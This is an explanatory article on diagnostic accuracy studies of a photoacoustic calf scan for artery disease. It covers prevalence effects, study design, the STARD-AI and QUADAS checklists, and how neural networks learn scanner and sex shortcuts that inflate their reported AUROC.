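In a two-group study the researchers decide how many of the participants are ill, and in Erlangen it was about half. As the wristband example showed, the share of positive results that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends on the prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who have the disease:

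predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [ sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ]

The table compares a test that has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity with one that has 90% for both, the level that the 4.9-fold inflation would imply:

| Share of people tested who are ill | Positive results that are right, 95% test | Positive results that are right, 90% test |
|---|---|---|
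| 50%, as in a typical two-group study | 95% | 90% |
| 33%, as in San Diego | 90% | 82% |
| 5%, as in a screening programme | 50% | 32% |

In a population with 5% prevalence, a positive result from the Erlangen scan would be right 56% of the time, based on its validation figures. That would fall to 18% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the lower ends of their intervals. UC San Diego presents the toe sensor as a quick way to screen for the disease, and screening would bring in many more healthy people than a vascular laboratory sees.

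Researchers cannot calculate predictive values directly from a two-group study because the patients and controls come from a population of unknown size, as *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains. A nested design solves this by drawing both from one defined group of people with suspected disease, whose size the researchers know.

### The next study for the calf scan

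Two-group studies are useful at the start because a measurement that cannot separate obvious patients from healthy people is not worth testing on difficult cases. In the Erlangen derivation group, the AUROC at rest was 0.65 for oxygen-free haemoglobin and 0.58 for oxygen-carrying haemoglobin, and both confidence intervals included 0.5. After scanning 51 people, the researchers could discard those two measurements, and they learned that the exercise was worth including.

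The next study should enrol consecutive patients who arrive at several new hospitals with leg pain on walking, until it reaches a planned number. Staff would use the threshold of 0.52, fixed in advance. Everyone, including people with stiff arteries, would have the same reference imaging of the arteries, interpreted by doctors who do not know the scan result. If a third of the patients had the disease, enrolling 600 would provide the 200 cases needed for an interval of about 91% to 98%. If only 5% had it, the same precision would require 4,000 people. The need for so many participants is the usual reason for using the two-group design instead. Hyde and colleagues explain in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of conference abstracts, that they had to use this design for a school hearing test because so few children had the condition.

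The study would also need a rule for where to measure. Clinicians in Erlangen marked the muscle region by hand. Schillinger, Schlereth and colleagues (2026), in *Tissue-Aware Digital Twins for Fluence and Skin Tone Modeling in Photoacoustic Imaging*, reanalysed those scans together with data from an earlier study and found that the haemoglobin readings varied with the depth of the chosen region. They note that photoacoustic scanners tend to show higher oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Since a low reading counts as disease, that error would make the test miss patients among them.

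### STARD-AI and QUADAS

STARD is a list of what researchers should report about a diagnostic accuracy study. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present a version for AI with 18 new or modified items. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state:

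- whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series
- whether they fixed the threshold beforehand or explored several
- how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other diagnoses the rest had
- whether the data match how common the disease is among the intended users
- how any outside test data differ from the training data
- a table of test results against the reference, and confidence intervals for the accuracy figures

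The San Diego paper reports disease severity in detail, but its main text has no table of right and wrong results because the researchers set no threshold. The checklist item on other diagnoses would have drawn attention to the lack of patients with back and hip pain in the Erlangen study. A study with a weak design can still meet every item on the checklist if its authors describe the weakness.

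QUADAS helps reviewers judge how far to trust such studies. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* includes questions about whether the researchers avoided a case-control (two-group) design and whether they specified the threshold in advance. The Erlangen validation used a case-control design, which counts against it, but its threshold was specified in advance.

*QUADAS-3*, a revision published in February 2026 (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues), has reviewers begin by describing the ideal trial for their question. They then rate each accuracy figure, rather than the whole study, for risk of bias and for applicability to that question. For a review of whether the calf scan can identify the cause of unexplained leg pain, the ideal trial would enrol people with unexplained leg pain. The 96% figures from Erlangen would therefore rate poorly on applicability, however carefully the team had scanned its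 volunteers.

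## A photoacoustic disease model that learned to recognise the scanner

The Erlangen calf scan reduces each image to one number and compares it with a fixed threshold. A neural network could use the whole image and might find signs of disease that the number misses. It might also rely on which scanner took each image, a form of shortcut learning. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether a network would do this, using scans from three trials at the same hospital, including the calf scan study.

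According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), earlier researchers found diagnostic models that relied on a shortcut: the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, or surgeons' ink marks on the skin. Other models relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and so picked out patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

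### From a light pulse to an image

A photoacoustic scanner's laser pulses, each a few billionths of a second long, set off ultrasound by heating whatever absorbs the light. Rietberg, Gröhl and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging*, give the starting pressure at each spot as

pressure = Γ × μ × Φ

Here Γ is how efficiently the tissue turns heat into pressure, μ is how strongly the spot absorbs light, and Φ is how much light reaches it. Doctors want to know μ because it depends on the blood.

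The Erlangen scanners have 256 ultrasound sensors in an arc. If a wave reaches a sensor 13 microseconds after the pulse, it came from 20 mm away, given the speed of sound in soft tissue. For each point in the image, software calculates when a wave from there should reach each sensor, then adds up the sensors' readings at those times.

The equipment affects the result at every step. If the membrane at the tip of the probe lets through 10% less light, every signal is 10% weaker, and the software cannot distinguish this from tissue that absorbs less. A sensor that has stopped working adds only noise to the sum, which leaves streaks in the image.

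### Traces of four scanners

Bender and colleagues examined four MSOT Acuity Echo scanners, made by the German company iThera Medical. They fixed the probes of three scanners above a glass tank of water and made more than 45,000 recordings. Water has no disease or anatomy, so differences between the recordings come from the scanners. The researchers studied the fourth, scanner 1, using its images of people's calves.

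| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 | Scanner 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Without CE mark | With CE mark | Without CE mark | Without CE mark |
| Probe membrane | Scatters light strongly | More transparent | Scatters light strongly | More transparent |
| Broken sensors, of 256 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Sensors that respond too early | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Recordings | Calves | Calves and water | Water | Water |

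The scanners also differed in laser energy at each wavelength and in random sensor noise. Electrical interference caused ring-shaped patterns in scanner 1 but not in scanner 2. Skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in scanner 2's images, possibly because its probe held a different amount of the fluid that carries sound to the sensors. Some of these differences were tiny. For example, scanner 2's early sensors were ahead by at most 62 nanoseconds, in which time sound travels about 0.1 mm, or one pixel.

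Scanners 1 and 2 had recorded 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with claudication. (The paper's breakdown by scanner and sex adds up to three people fewer.) The researchers used only the scans from before exercise, and tried to remove the traces in five steps:

1. Shift the early sensors' signals back into line with their neighbours.
2. Filter out the interference in the outermost 64 sensors. Filtering all 256 also weakened the signal from tissue.
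3. Average eight consecutive recordings to reduce random noise.
4. Replace each broken sensor's signal with an estimate from the nearest working ones.
5. Move each image so that the skin lies at the same depth.

After the corrections, the images looked much more alike, and a measure of how strongly they depend on the scanner, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.19. The same measure for disease stayed at about 0.04, so the corrections probably didn't remove much useful signal. The scanner still affected the images more than the disease did.

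A neural network was then trained to identify the scanner from the corrected images of 160 people, and it did so with an AUROC of 1.0 in 64 others. With the images cropped to a square of calf 3 mm wide, about 1% of the full image, the AUROC was still 0.98 using several wavelengths and 0.74 using only one. The same type of network, trained to detect the disease in balanced data, reached an AUROC of about 0.77.

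### The phi coefficient

A model gains from recognising the scanner only if the scanner goes with the disease in its training data. The phi coefficient, φ, measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, r, with each property coded as 0 or 1. In one of the researchers' training sets, patients came mostly from scanner 2:

| | Healthy | Diseased | Total |
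|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Scanner 2 | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 96 |

The formula is

φ = (diseased on 1 × healthy on 2 − diseased on 2 × healthy on 1) / √(product of the four totals)

which gives (12 × 12 − 36 × 36) / 48², or −0.5. The sign shows which scanner has more of the patients. At −1 all the patients come from scanner 2 and all the volunteers from scanner 1, at +1 it is the other way round, and at 0 the scanner reveals nothing about the disease.

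The totals in this table look balanced, since half the people are ill and each scanner recorded half the people. A researcher who checks only the totals will miss the problem.

### What happened as the link grew

Bender and colleagues built training sets of 96 people at nine values of φ from −1 to 1, always with the same totals. For each value, they trained five networks and averaged their scores. They tested every network on the same 64 people, 16 for each combination of scanner and health. They then weighted these four groups differently to calculate the AUROC for test data with any φ.

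The table shows the results for the sets in which patients were mostly scanned on scanner 2. The "scanner alone" column gives the AUROC of a baseline that classifies everyone scanned on scanner 2 as ill, without using any calf data. This AUROC is (1 + |φ|)/2.

| φ in training | Scanner alone | Network, test data with the same link | Network, no link | Network, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
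| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| −0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

When the test data have the same link as the training data, the AUROC rises as the network gets worse at recognising the disease. A maker who trained a network at −0.75 could report an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the network trained on balanced data. If the link were reversed, the maker's network would score a healthy person higher than a patient in three out of four pairs.

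At φ = −0.25, the same-link score is 0.77, the same as the balanced network's, so it doesn't reveal the bias. The bias appears when the test link varies over its full range, where this network's AUROC ran from 0.87 to 0.59 while the balanced network's stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. With 64 test people, each of these figures is uncertain by 0.1 or more, but the same drift appeared when the researchers linked the disease to scanner 1 instead. Stronger links did less harm in that direction, and a network trained at +0.5 still reached 0.75 on balanced data.

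The network trained at φ = −0.5 correctly cleared healthy people 50 percentage points more often when their image came from scanner 1 than from scanner 2, but detected disease in patients 31 points less often. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the reported figures support this one.) The network would therefore raise many false alarms in a hospital that owned only scanner 2 and miss more patients in one that owned only scanner 1. At φ = ±1, the networks' yes-or-no answers depended only on the scanner.

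The researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced the networks most. For networks trained on balanced data, these were mainly central regions of the calf. As the link grew, they shifted towards the edges and the area above the skin, where there is no tissue. At −1 they followed an arc that matches scanner 1's interference pattern.

Even a well-designed network can learn to do this. In the set with φ = −0.5, knowing the scanner gives an AUROC of 0.75, nearly as high as the signs of disease give, and the scanner is far easier to recognise. Using both gives the best predictions for people recruited in the same way. If the disease were as easy to see as the scanner, the network would gain less from using the scanner, so the same φ could do less harm in another study.

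### How far the result carries

The paper presents its finding as a warning about scanners of one model, but scanners 1 and 2 were different versions, with different membranes. Two units of the same version might be harder to tell apart, but they probably wouldn't be identical, since scanners 3 and 4 both lacked a CE mark and still differed in their membranes and broken sensors.

The network may have learned to recognise one trial's staff or procedures as well as the scanner. An earlier paper by the same group used two of the three trials and describes only a CE-marked scanner, so most of scanner 1's images appear to come from the remaining trial. If it did learn these, the name "scanner fingerprint" would be too narrow, but the danger to a disease model would be the same.

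All the images went through one reconstruction method, and another might leave weaker traces. Bender and colleagues also report the same pattern in a second type of network, but their supplement prints identical AUROC tables for both types, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Until they correct it, those figures add no independent support.

### Why a random split hides the fault

Suppose a team collects the data in the two-by-two table above and sets aside a random quarter of the people for testing. About three quarters of the people measured on scanner 2 are ill, and the random split roughly preserves that proportion in the training and test sets. The network learns to associate scanner 2 with disease, which raises its test accuracy. A subject-wise split doesn't help, because the new people in the test set were measured on the same scanners. Cross-validation repeats the same test,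 and a larger test set only makes the misleading figure more precise.

*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports a real case, in which 460 MRI examinations from three scanners were used to judge how badly scarred a liver was. When trained on data from all three scanners, one model had an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis (the most severe stage) on patients from the scanner with the fewest patients. When trained only on data from the other two scanners, its AUROC on those patients was 0.171, much worse than guessing.

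The cause was a software error that had cut the liver out of 115 examinations and left zeros for most of their measurements. On the two larger scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, compared with about half of all patients there, so the model could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. When every scanner was in the training data, the model could learn this exception too, and the error stayed hidden. After the researchers fixed the software, the two scores were 0.568 and 0.519, so part of the original 0.726 had come from the error.

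With all scanners in training, this model and a neural network ranked patients by severity about equally well, but the network was clearly better on a scanner left out of training. The evidence covers only three scanners, one of which had guided the team's earlier choices. Still, the audit shows how the usual kind of test can miss a fault that affects a quarter of the data.

### Volunteers first, patients later

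A study with a single scanner can have the same fault, because a scanner changes with time. Sensors fail, membranes get scratched, technicians service the machine and the maker updates its software. If a team recruits its volunteers in spring and its patients in summer, any such change in between becomes a difference between the groups. The dimming lamp in the glucose example caused the same problem within one session.

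Suppose a team scans 50 volunteers and then 50 patients, and a sensor breaks halfway through the patients, leaving streaks in the last 25 patients' images. The correlation φ between streaks and disease is then 0.58, and a rule that calls everyone with streaks ill has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 100%. If the sensor breaks between the two groups instead, φ is 1 and the rule classifies everyone correctly. Two-group studies are prone to this problem because volunteers are usually easier to find and can start sooner.

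The remedy is to recruit both groups over the same months and mix them within each week. Regular scans of a water tank would also help by showing when the machine changed.

Health and scanner can also be linked by chance. Even if they are unrelated in the population, φ in a sample of n people has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. In a study of 60 people, φ will be beyond ±0.25 about one time in 20, and Bender and colleagues saw bias when φ was that large.

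### Patient sex as a shortcut

A model can also use cues from patients' bodies. The earlier paper, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), used calf images from 147 people. One network could tell men from women with an AUROC of 0.75, almost as well as another could detect peripheral artery disease (0.79). The first network may have relied on the thickness of skin and fat.

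The researchers then varied how the disease was distributed between the sexes in training sets of 48 people. When all the patients in training were men, the AUROC was 0.21 lower on balanced test data than on test data with the same imbalance. Networks trained on more unequal data also tended to miss the disease in women more often. These effect sizes are rough estimates because the test data came from only 40 people, and the interval for the sex network's 0.75 is 0.52 to 0.94.

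Unlike the choice of scanner, sex affects how likely a person is to have the disease, and doctors may reasonably take it into account. The link becomes a problem when the training data exaggerate it, which can easily happen during recruitment. In the calf scan study, 34 of the 50 patients were men, against about 22 of the 52 volunteers, which gives a φ of 0.26. That study used a fixed threshold, which could not learn this link, but a network trained on the same people could.

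### Hiding the scanner or breaking the link

The five signal-correction steps were meant to hide which scanner had produced each image. They made the images cleaner, but the network still identified the scanner every time. Pritha and colleagues used standard statistical methods to adjust each MRI scanner's measurements to a common scale, and a model could still identify the scanner almost perfectly. They also trained a network with a penalty for recognising the scanner, but it did no better on a new scanner than the original network did.

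Hiding the scanner may not be necessary, either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a model whose internal data reveal the scanner does not necessarily rely on it. Bender's networks support this. After balanced training, their early layers still contained clear traces of the scanner, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate on both scanners.

Balancing the data worked because it made the scanner useless as a cue. Ideally, a study recruits equal shares of patients and volunteers on every scanner. A team that already has unbalanced data can instead exclude people until the four groups are the same size. With φ = −0.5, that leaves 12 people in each group, or 48 of 96. With φ = −0.75, it leaves 24 in total. With φ = −1, it leaves nobody, because every patient was scanned on scanner 2 and every healthy person on scanner 1, and no later analysis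 can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the disease.

Another approach keeps all participants in the training data and corrects the model's output. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes adjusting predictions for how common the disease was in each training group. In the set with φ = −0.5, a person on scanner 2 had odds of 3 to 1 of being ill before their calf was examined, and the adjustment would remove that factor. The method clearly beat the alternatives on chest X-rays with and without drains. It needs a list of the groups, which is easy to make for scanners but hard for a sensor that failed on an unknown day.

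Whatever the training method, the maker can test for the fault with a modest set of people from every combination of scanner and health. If the totals are equal, the figures for any φ follow from those of the four groups:

sensitivity = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on scanner 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on scanner 2

specificity = (1 − φ)/2 × specificity on scanner 1 + (1 + φ)/2 × specificity on scanner 2

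An invented model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on scanner 1, and 90% and 40% on scanner 2. At φ = −0.5, its overall sensitivity appears to be 83% and its specificity 78%. These figures fall to 75% and 65% at φ = 0, and to 68% and 53% at φ = +0.5. A model that worked equally well on both scanners would give nearly the same figures each time. The four groups need enough people, though, because with 16 in each, as in Bender's test set, one person changes a group's figure by 6 points.

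This calculation covers only scanners in the test set. A hospital that buys the software will usually run it on a different scanner, with its own membrane and broken sensors. Pritha and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also leave each scanner out of training in turn and report those results next to the pooled ones.
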